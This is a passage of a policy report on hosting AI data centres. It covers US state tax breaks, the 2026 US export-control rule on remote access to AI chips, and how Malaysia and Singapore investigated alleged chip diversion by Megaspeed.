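At 100 MW, the model site is much smaller than the sites that now train the most advanced AI models. The researchers argue that the difference matters little because most costs rise in proportion to size. But bargaining power may not rise in proportion, because few places can supply a gigawatt. The developer of a very large site therefore has fewer alternatives, and a host with enough electricity can ask for more.

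Tax can still matter. India's tax holiday could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as a year's delay would cost. The model's ranking excludes the holiday because India had not yet implemented it.

The researchers also want democracies to host more of the world's AI computing, and Phillips-Robins advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025. A finding that governments should move faster suits their policy goal. But they also advise governments not to spend public money on such a profitable industry, and developers are unlikely to welcome that advice.

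### What tax incentives buy

Between 38 and 40 US states offer data centres tax breaks, according to Robinson. The most expensive are usually sales tax exemptions for servers and other equipment. Their cost is hard to predict because it rises with every chip an operator buys, including replacements. Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in the 2025 fiscal year, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers* (2026). Virginia's exemption also costs about $1.6 billion a year, and Georgia's reached an estimated $2.5 billion in 2026.

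A tax break is worth its cost only if it attracts projects that would otherwise go elsewhere. A Georgia state audit found that 70% of the state's data centre projects would have come without the tax break. If those projects were typical in size, Georgia gave up about $2.30 in revenue on projects that would have come anyway for every $1 it gave up on projects the tax break attracted.

Permanent jobs are a weak justification for subsidies. A data centre can operate with a few dozen employees, and temporary construction work often inflates the promised job numbers, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. The institute campaigns against these subsidies, but *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft paper from the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, also describes data centres as having a "thin permanent payroll". If the model's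 100 MW site had 50 permanent staff, $338 million in state incentives would come to nearly $7 million per job.

Local tax revenue is a better argument, because a county may collect property tax from a data centre even when the state waives its sales tax. Local officials can therefore have good reason to welcome a project that loses money for the state. The AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* page also recommends limiting local property tax breaks to three years and 50%, with an independent cost-benefit study open to the public at least 90 days before approval.

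Several states have started to withdraw their offers:

- Ohio has suspended its exemption.
- Arizona's budget freezes its exemption through 2029, as Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reports.
- In Illinois, lawmakers did not act, so the governor ordered a pause on future tax breaks, according to Raju (2026), in *Future data center tax breaks on hold*.
- Washington's governor wants to end the state's last exemption for new data centres, make operators disclose their water and energy use, and ban public agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements about projects. The legislature would have to approve the plan.

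Both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature passed repeal language in June, but no repeal reached the governor, so the state isn't on this list. According to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026), the state replaced refunds with a waiver it doesn't track in 2021 and can't say precisely how much each of Amazon's claims costs.

Virginia kept its exemption but added a capped tax on data centres' electricity use (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, reports that it is the first statewide tax of this kind in the country. A tax on electricity use suits a state with many existing sites, because their operators can't easily leave.

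*Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that repealing these exemptions could raise the cost of new projects by more than 7%. It is too early to know how many projects will move because of this. Each state that withdraws its tax break also makes it safer for the next to do so, since developers have fewer places left to go.

### Does competing on speed weaken oversight?

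Hosts that compete on speed instead of tax may cut the studies and hearings that oversight depends on. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that shorter reviews could miss environmental risks and that faster grid connections could strain old equipment. Competition makes this worse because, if neighbouring states all halve their review times, each knows less about its projects and none gains an advantage. Poor siting is also harder to reverse than a tax cut, which a state can undo fairly quickly.

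The researchers reply that a fast track can come with conditions. A government could move a project to the front of the queue if the developer uses clean energy, pays for grid upgrades, brings backup power or agrees to use less electricity when the grid is short. They cite the UK's AI Growth Zones and Australia's National AI Plan as models for such a policy, though they say it is not yet clear whether either will speed up projects as hoped. France has identified 12 data centre sites where land permitting is already complete, so a developer can start sooner without officials skipping that review.

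Some developers seem willing to make this kind of trade. Area Development's *The AI Arms Race Comes to Your Backyard* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed "AI Economic Zones", in which communities would get support for research, training and local technology companies in return for faster permits. Microsoft introduced a programme of community commitments after local opposition stopped one of its projects in Wisconsin. Developers have a practical reason to offer more, because 25 projects were cancelled over local opposition in 2025, up from two in 2023, according to the magazine. Cutting corners can also cause delays, as it did with Virginia's Digital Gateway.

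Conditions on a fast track work only if the host can enforce them after the developer has received the benefit. A government can hold a deposit or keep the right to reduce the site's power, but a promise of future clean energy is much harder to enforce once the chips are running. The conditions the researchers suggest cover electricity and the economy, not who uses the computing power. A host that wanted this information could require the developer to disclose its tenants as a condition of the fast track, when the developer has the most to gain from agreeing.

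## How do chip-exporting countries control clusters abroad?

Countries that supply chips oversee clusters abroad through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses. A host government can ask about a site's tenants while the developer still needs a permit. The supplier country can ask too, and can ask again whenever the operator wants more chips. US controls matter most for AI clusters because US companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls.

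### How a licence requirement follows a chip

American export rules continue to apply to AI chips even after a buyer owns them outright. The rules cover exports (shipments out of the United States), reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another), and in-country transfers, in which a chip gets a new user or a new use within the same foreign country, even if it doesn't move.

Suppose a Singaporean company buys Nvidia H100s for a data centre in Johor. The table applies the rules in force since 19 November 2026.

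| Event | Legal term | US licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships the chips from California to Johor | Export | Yes, because Malaysia is one of five newly listed countries |
| The company sells some chips to another firm in Johor | In-country transfer | Yes, unless the other firm has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |
| It moves some chips to Norway | Reexport | Generally not, unless it knows the new site will do enough work for Chinese or other restricted companies |
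| It rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese AI developer | In-country transfer | Yes, because the use has changed |

Factories in Taiwan make most AI chips, so many never enter the United States. US rules still apply to these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain US technology or software, or in plants that depend on them. Practically every advanced AI chip meets that description. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the November rule keeps the provision's worldwide scope.

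Building a chip into a foreign server doesn't exempt it from US export controls. US rules normally don't cover a foreign product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25%. The November rule removes that exemption for advanced chips when someone in the supply chain knows they are going to a prohibited use.

The United States can't enforce these rules inside Malaysia by itself, but it can penalise companies within its reach and block further sales. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods.

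### From the China controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the current controls on 7 October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and supercomputer parts to China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them and required licences for shipments to other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, whose status has since changed.

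These controls covered where chips went but not who used them remotely. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that suppliers needed a licence to sell to it in China.

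In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied to the whole world. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, explained its three groups of countries in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*:

| Countries | Treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | No limit |
| Most of the world | Easy approval up to about 1,700 H100s; ordinary licences up to a national cap of about 50,000; more for approved operators |
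| China and other countries under US arms embargoes | No chips |

To get approval, an operator had to meet security standards, account for its chips twice a year and accept inspections. The rule also controlled exports of the most powerful closed AI models. The cap would have let Washington decide roughly how large clusters could grow in host countries such as Malaysia or Brazil. But the rule still didn't cover remote access, as Heim pointed out at the time.

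The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and several allies had opposed. It left the text in place, and companies weren't sure which of the older restrictions still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the announcement gave Chinese companies a way to obtain chips for sites outside China. BIS closed this route about a year later with guidance that such sales needed a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that legitimate data centre operators could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice".

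In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licences to export moderately powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China itself. But Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act the same month to control cloud access. The November rule dealt with remote access before the bill became law, and it formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

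### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule. Such rules apply immediately and the public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual consultation.

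The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

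The rule creates two licence requirements, one based on a data centre's customers and the other on its country.

| | Customer requirement | Country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere abroad | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What needs a licence | Chips for a site that gives "significant" computing power to restricted companies | Any shipment or transfer of advanced chips to or within the country |
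| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if monthly reports are filed |
| Main concern | Remote access | Chips moving on to forbidden buyers |

Under the customer requirement, a restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies when the supplier has "knowledge" of the planned use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

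The rule treats renting out a chip as a use of the chip rather than an export, and requires a licence to export or transfer chips for that use. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies after it has received its chips, the owner or operator must apply for a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't an outright ban.

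Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". The threat works because operators need new chips every few years.

BIS counts computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. If it counted each site separately, a developer could rent a permitted amount at each of five connected sites and use them together. The biggest clusters already extend beyond one building. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes efforts by Google, Cisco and Marvell to connect data centres across regions. But ordinary cloud services also balance work and copy data between sites, and Morrison Foerster advises operators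 to check whether the definition covers their sites.

The exclusion for American companies applies only to the country requirement. Microsoft, for instance, could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one. If Microsoft then rented enough of those chips to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence.

### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

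Computing power is "significant" if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a chip from looking more powerful just because it does less precise arithmetic. The calculation excludes the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for data containing many zeros.

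At least 758 H100s are needed to exceed the threshold (12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96). Nvidia's current Blackwell chip, used in its GB200 systems, performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 40,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed the threshold | 758 | 301 |
| Servers or racks | 95 servers of 8 chips | Just over 4 racks of 72 chips |
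| IT power | About 1 MW | About 0.54 MW |

The power figures are based on 10.2 kilowatts per H100 server and the IEA's 130 kilowatts per Blackwell rack. Cooling and other overhead would raise the Blackwell total to 0.65–0.76 megawatts.

The November threshold is tiny compared with a regional cluster. The IEA's definition starts at 500 MW, so a Chinese tenant could trigger the requirement by using about a thousandth of the smallest regional cluster. Abilene has computing power equal to about a million H100s, more than 1,300 times the threshold. The threshold is also less than half of the 1,700 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let most countries import with little difficulty.

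BIS justifies the threshold by arguing that this much computing can train or run advanced AI models. The argument is weak for training the largest models. At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to train a model using 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed models.

A low licensing threshold makes it harder to split a large rental between unrelated companies. A developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators and have 7,000 chips without anyone needing a licence. Training one model across ten unconnected sites would be difficult, but running a copy of a finished model at each site would be easy, because running a model needs far fewer chips than training one.

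The threshold would be stricter if several small Chinese tenants at one site counted together, but it isn't clear whether they do. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a total for restricted companies in the plural. The threshold is also fixed, so as chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to exceed it. Once a chip has slightly more than four times the TPP of a GB200 chip, a single rack of 72 will exceed the threshold.

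### The case for controlling remote access

Supporters of the rule argue that it makes little sense to stop a Chinese developer from buying a chip but let it rent the same chip in another country. Distance hardly affects training, so the developer loses very little by renting. BIS warns that restricted companies could use rented computing power to develop models for weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step in keeping chips from people with bad intentions.

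Chinese companies were using the gap. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). At 36,000 TPP each, 2,000 B200s total 72 million TPP, six times the new threshold.

There is also an argument for leaving the gap open. An operator can cut off a tenant who rents chips, but nobody outside China can easily switch off chips that a company owns there. If Chinese developers can't rent American chips, they have more reason to smuggle them or buy Chinese ones. Smuggling was already lucrative before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that racks of Nvidia's B300 chips were fetching $2.8 million on the black market.

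Case-by-case licensing partly answers this objection, since BIS could approve rentals that it can monitor and cut off. BIS would also learn who the larger tenants are. How well this works depends on which rentals BIS approves, and the rule gives it a lot of freedom to decide.

### Objections to the rule

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries, since the list includes Brazil and omits Norway, where ByteDance used chips. But the list mainly addresses chips disappearing after delivery, while the customer requirement covers rentals in Norway as much as in Malaysia. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

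The exclusion for American companies is harder to defend to a host government because it gives them an advantage over local operators that may have equally good records. The US government has a practical reason for the difference, since it can investigate and punish an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. But because the rule works through exports, it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese developer might therefore be able to rent chips in Texas that it couldn't rent in Johor without a licence.

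Lawyers also dispute how the rule treats earlier deployments. BIS calls the customer requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", but Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments with Chinese remote users as "contestable". Operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and to the more recent guidance that let them keep using their chips. A government can change its rules for the future, but it has a weaker case for treating arrangements it had apparently allowed as violations. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

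Compliance could be expensive, especially if it means losing customers. ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so refusing similar tenants could ruin a young company. Waiting for a licence also costs money. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of a 100 MW American site, a three-month delay cost the developer $178 million. If costs are similar in Malaysia, a three-month wait could cost a local operator more than lawyers and customer checks would.

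The rule will also be difficult to enforce. Suppliers and operators must investigate direct and indirect ownership, but a tenant's name may reveal little. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing didn't directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The exception for recommender systems also requires checks on how chips are used, because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. BIS has few people to do those checks.

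BIS can put pressure on a small number of chip suppliers, which can refuse to sell to operators they don't trust, so it doesn't have to watch every data centre. A week before the rule came out, Downing reported that Nvidia had already set a 51% non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips. If the quota refers to capacity, a partner with 10,000 GB200 chips could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, whereas the rule would allow only 300 without a licence. But suppliers have an interest in selling more chips, so their checks are no substitute for an independent inspection.

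### What the rule means for the host

In the example of the Singaporean operator in Johor that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese developer, the chips would total about 79 million TPP if they are H100s, more than six times the rule's threshold. The rule would therefore require the operator to get an American licence by 17 February 2027, even though it does no business in the United States. BIS would decide whether to grant the licence, and the rule gives neither Malaysia nor Singapore a formal role in the decision.

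In this position, a host's cluster is also subject to another government's conditions. Malaysia keeps its own powers over the site, so it can still ban a tenant that the United States has approved. But it can't approve a tenant for the purposes of American law, and it has no right to see the licence application. The monthly reports on American-owned sites go to Washington, though the host could require operators to send it the same information if its law allows this.

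The rule gives host governments a strong reason to help enforce it, though it doesn't directly order them to do anything. The Commerce Department will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the listed governments reacted cautiously. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, and began talks with US officials about the details. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised to scrutinise data centres more closely, while Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Malaysia had already begun checking whether imported chips had left the country.

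A host could instead pass a blocking statute that forbids its operators from giving the US government information about their tenants. The operators would then risk losing their supply of new chips.

A host government would have to negotiate with Washington to get a formal say. It could offer inspections or its own checks on tenants in return for faster licences, advance notice of decisions or access to the reports. Singapore and Malaysia have something useful to offer, because their officials can enter a data centre and count the chips.

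## What could Malaysia see and control when its data centres came under suspicion?

In November 2026 Malaysia's government had to find out whether a tenant in the country's data centres had sent American AI chips on to other countries. Officials could enter the buildings and seize equipment. But Malaysia had required very little of the companies there, so officials started with few records of who was using the chips or for what.

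### How Johor became a hub

*Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that approved data centre investment in Malaysia rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4% of all approved investment, to RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion) in the first half of 2026, or 43.9%. Approvals are plans, and companies may never spend all of this money.

*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that on 4 November the investment, trade and industry minister, Johari Ghani, said the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum power demand of about 23.5 GW. Only 55 or 56 were operating, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). Teoh puts the industry's capacity at about 1.4 GW, so the maximum demand is nearly 17 times as high. Some of that demand may never materialise. A former manager of a Malaysian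 project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed large electricity contracts early to lock in the price, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The expected profit could outweigh the penalty for not using the power.

Johor is Malaysia's main data-centre hub largely because it is next to Singapore, whose limits on new data centres pushed demand across the strait. A signal covers 50 km of optical fibre in about a quarter of a millisecond, so a site in Johor can serve customers in Singapore almost as quickly as a local one. A company can also keep its head office and bankers in Singapore and put only the machines in Johor, which leaves the corporate records in one country and the chips in another.

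### The rules in force

Malaysia controlled chips mainly when they left the country. The table shows what its rules required at each stage before November 2026.

| Event | Malaysian requirement | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arrive | Customs declaration, but no import permit or licence | What the importer declares |
| A data centre leases space to a tenant | No duty to disclose the end users | Whatever officials ask about or see on a visit |
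| The tenant rents computing to a customer abroad | No export permit, because no chip moves | Nothing automatically |
| Chips leave or pass through | Export permit, according to the trade ministry | The declared buyer and destination |

The export permit dates from 14 July 2025, when the ministry issued a directive under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. This section is a catch-all clause. It lets the ministry control goods that are not on its list of strategic items when someone may use them for weapons of mass destruction. The law firms Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim have both explained how the directive applies to AI chips:

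1. The exporter checks the chip against performance thresholds, which largely copy the American ones.
2. If the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may support a "restricted activity", it must notify the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipment.
3. The secretariat decides whether the chips may leave and whether the exporter needs a permit.
4. The exporter applies for the permit, attaching a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification.

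A restricted activity is helping to develop, make, store or use weapons of mass destruction or the systems that deliver them, or doing business with people who do. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use doesn't have to give notice.

The ministry describes a much broader rule, under which anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of or through Malaysia needs a permit. Malaysia also told the World Trade Organization in July 2026 that it had "non-automatic licensing" for exports of advanced AI chips (WTO 2026). In practice, exporters may well follow the ministry's version. But if a company in Johor sent 500 H100s to an online shoe shop in Shanghai without telling anyone, it could argue in court that the notice requirement didn't apply because the shop's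 business has nothing to do with weapons, even though the chips are far above the performance threshold. The requirement would clearly apply if the shop also supplied a missile programme and the exporter had reason to suspect it.

An individual who deliberately commits an offence can face up to ten years in prison and a fine of RM10 million. The penalties may deter a large company less, because the maximum fine for a company is RM20 million, or about $5 million. Two racks of Nvidia's B300 chips were reportedly selling for more than that on the black market.

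The paperwork also gives the United States more influence than Malaysia's official position suggests. The ministry says Malaysia doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But if an exporter needs a Malaysian permit and the application must include an American re-export licence, an American refusal effectively blocks the Malaysian permit too.

### The allegations against Megaspeed

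Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rents space in Malaysian data centres and fills it with its own servers. The two companies became front-page news in early November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed director.

Two separate allegations matter for Malaysia. The first is diversion, that someone moved restricted chips from South-east Asia to China. The second, described in Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026), is that the chips stayed in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia but Chinese customers used them over a network.

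Any diversion could break both American and Malaysian law, depending on when the chips left and what the exporter knew. The July 2025 directive doesn't apply to earlier shipments, although an older list of strategic items might cover some of them. Remote use is legally separate from diversion, so a Chinese customer on a Speedmatrix server is not evidence of chip smuggling. No Malaysian export rule covers remote use, and the United States only began requiring licences for large rentals of this kind on 19 November 2026.

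American and Singaporean investigations were still open in late November, and Malaysia was doing its own checks. No government had announced proof that Megaspeed's chips had left Malaysia.

### What Malaysian ministers said

The government's account changed several times within a week. According to Teoh, Johari said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Astro Awani's *Malaysia sedia bekerjasama dalam siasatan Speedmatrix jika terima permohonan rasmi* (2026) reports that two days later Johari said he didn't see what law the government should apply if Speedmatrix rented a data centre and bought chips for its own use there. But he said the government would have to look into it if the chips were re-exported.

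On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's and Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry also denied having cleared either company. The Star's *No sign AI chips taken out* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, citing a report from the trade minister, Johari, said there was no indication that chips linked to the case had been exported. Anwar added that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States.

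The next day the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, revealed that the police had been investigating since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that he named Johari's ministry as the lead agency and said the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs were also involved. According to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026), the American complaint had come through the same ministry. Saifuddin didn't say whether the police had found any evidence to support it.

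These statements are barely compatible. The police may have been investigating diversion through Malaysia generally rather than Speedmatrix specifically, and ministers may not have counted the American complaint as a "formal request". Even so, the minister whose department led the investigation gave the public the impression that there wasn't one. Either the agencies weren't sharing what they knew or the government preferred not to mention the investigation. Either would make it harder for foreign officials and investors to rely on Malaysia's assurances.

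On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that local authorities would review whether chips brought into or routed through Malaysia had been re-exported and whether the shipments complied with domestic law. Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, add that he expected operators seeking advanced American chips to comply with American rules as well. Sim's position went further than Johari's nine days earlier, but he committed only to reviewing shipments, not to finding out who was using the chips.

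### What inspectors and customs officers could find out

Officials had already visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that the ministry called these visits routine and said they "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared". The warning is sensible, because what a visit proves depends on what the inspectors check.

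To test for diversion, inspectors would need records of what the company bought, what it imported into Malaysia and what is in the racks now. If Speedmatrix had imported 10,000 chips and the inspectors found 10,000 with the same serial numbers, none of those chips could be in China. If they found 8,000, the company would have to explain where the other 2,000 went. The ministry's statement of 13 November did not include such a count.

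Customs records are the obvious place to start, since importers must declare goods even without an import permit. But a customs form may describe a server without recording the chips inside it, and an importer may lie. Giving customs false information about these goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967, so Malaysia could prosecute a false declaration even if it couldn't prove a link to weapons.

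Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit would be more convincing if Malaysian officials could compare the results with Nvidia's sales records and inspect the servers.

None of these checks would identify the customers. Inspectors could find every chip in its proper rack and still not know that a developer in Shanghai was using all of them. To identify the customer, they would need contracts, account records and payment records. The central bank and the tax authority might trace money from foreign customers, which is one reason to have them on the task force, but they would learn little from a shell company's payment about who is behind the company.

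Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Speedmatrix leased 18 MW from the Singapore-based operator DayOne. If all 18 MW were available for computing hardware, they could run about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Together, the Blackwell chips would have about 33 times the computing power that triggers a licence requirement under the new American rule. Yet 18 MW is about 1.3% of Malaysia's 1.4 GW, so an official who looked only at national electricity figures could easily overlook this tenant.

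### The blacklist and the response

On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. According to Mustaffa, the three listed under Malaysia were Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, and the stated reason was a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting advanced computing hardware. Showing such a risk is easier than proving in court that they diverted chips.

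The ministry responded the same day by instructing the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) to tell data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Eleven days earlier, the ministry had said it didn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It was now asking operators to go further than the blacklist, which restricts what the companies may obtain but doesn't bar them from occupying a data centre.

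It isn't clear what would happen to an operator that ignored the request, which CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes as advice. The ministry promised action against anyone who broke the law, but it didn't name a law that forbids leasing space to a company blacklisted by the US.

DayOne had strong reasons to comply anyway. It was considering a stock market listing in the United States, and on 24 November it began telling its lenders that it was ending the Speedmatrix contract, according to Malaysiakini. Ending a lease can be quick, but it may make an investigation harder, because if the tenant takes its servers, officials have to track them and preserve its records. A host government that wants evidence should secure it before asking the landlord to remove the tenant.

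Banks had reacted before the blacklist. By 13 November, bankers had told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that the delays could last up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One executive said that no lender would deal with a company under US investigation. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost about RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in a few days as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

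These losses show that missing information can cost companies money even when they aren't accused of anything. Investors couldn't easily tell which operators depended on Megaspeed, so they marked down YTL because it might. The markdown isn't evidence that YTL did anything wrong. Public information about tenants, or at least a regulator that could credibly vouch for the other operators, might have limited the losses.

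### Nvidia's conditions

Nvidia had been asking for some information that Malaysia had not. It requires its cloud partners to provide some details about their customers and limits their Chinese business to 49%, according to Teoh. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so this limit may matter a good deal to some operators.

Nvidia, a private company, sets these conditions, and Malaysia can't rely on them as public oversight. They apply only to its partners, not to everyone who runs a data centre. Nvidia chooses what to ask and how strictly to check the answers, but it can't search a building or compel a bank to hand over records. It also has no general duty to share what it learns with the host government.

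On 30 November Johari urged Nvidia to be more transparent about the companies buying its chips, saying Malaysia needed this to enforce its own rules. The request was reasonable because the supplier's records are the best independent check on what an importer declares. But for chips already in Malaysia, the government could also require the operators to answer its questions directly. Nvidia's sales records wouldn't necessarily show who was renting a chip a year after it was sold.

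### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, since February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) stresses that they began without a request from another country. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and its investigators were looking for offences under Singaporean law, mainly false declarations about the purchase of servers.

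A fraud charge in Singapore avoids part of Malaysia's difficulty with the catch-all clause. A buyer who lies to a supplier about where servers are going may be committing fraud there, whether or not the servers have anything to do with weapons. The prosecutor doesn't have to enforce an American export rule or prove what a customer in China did with the chips.

But the prosecutor does need evidence of what the buyer told the supplier, and some of it is abroad. In 2025 Singapore asked for information about Supermicro, an American server maker, and said in November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts. Partly for this reason, the authorities found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations or committed related offences (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information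 to police*). They barred her from returning because she had given the police inaccurate information. Megaspeed and six other people remained under investigation.

Washington wanted governments in the region to stop diversion, but Singapore said it received little of the evidence it requested from Washington. Washington may have had reasons to hold back, such as protecting its own investigation. Still, Singapore's complaint weakens the idea that hosts are simply unwilling to enforce the rules.

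Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore charged another executive in November over purchases of 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The charge is unproven, but it suggests that ordinary fraud law can get a case to court where an export control law might not.

### Where Malaysia drew the line

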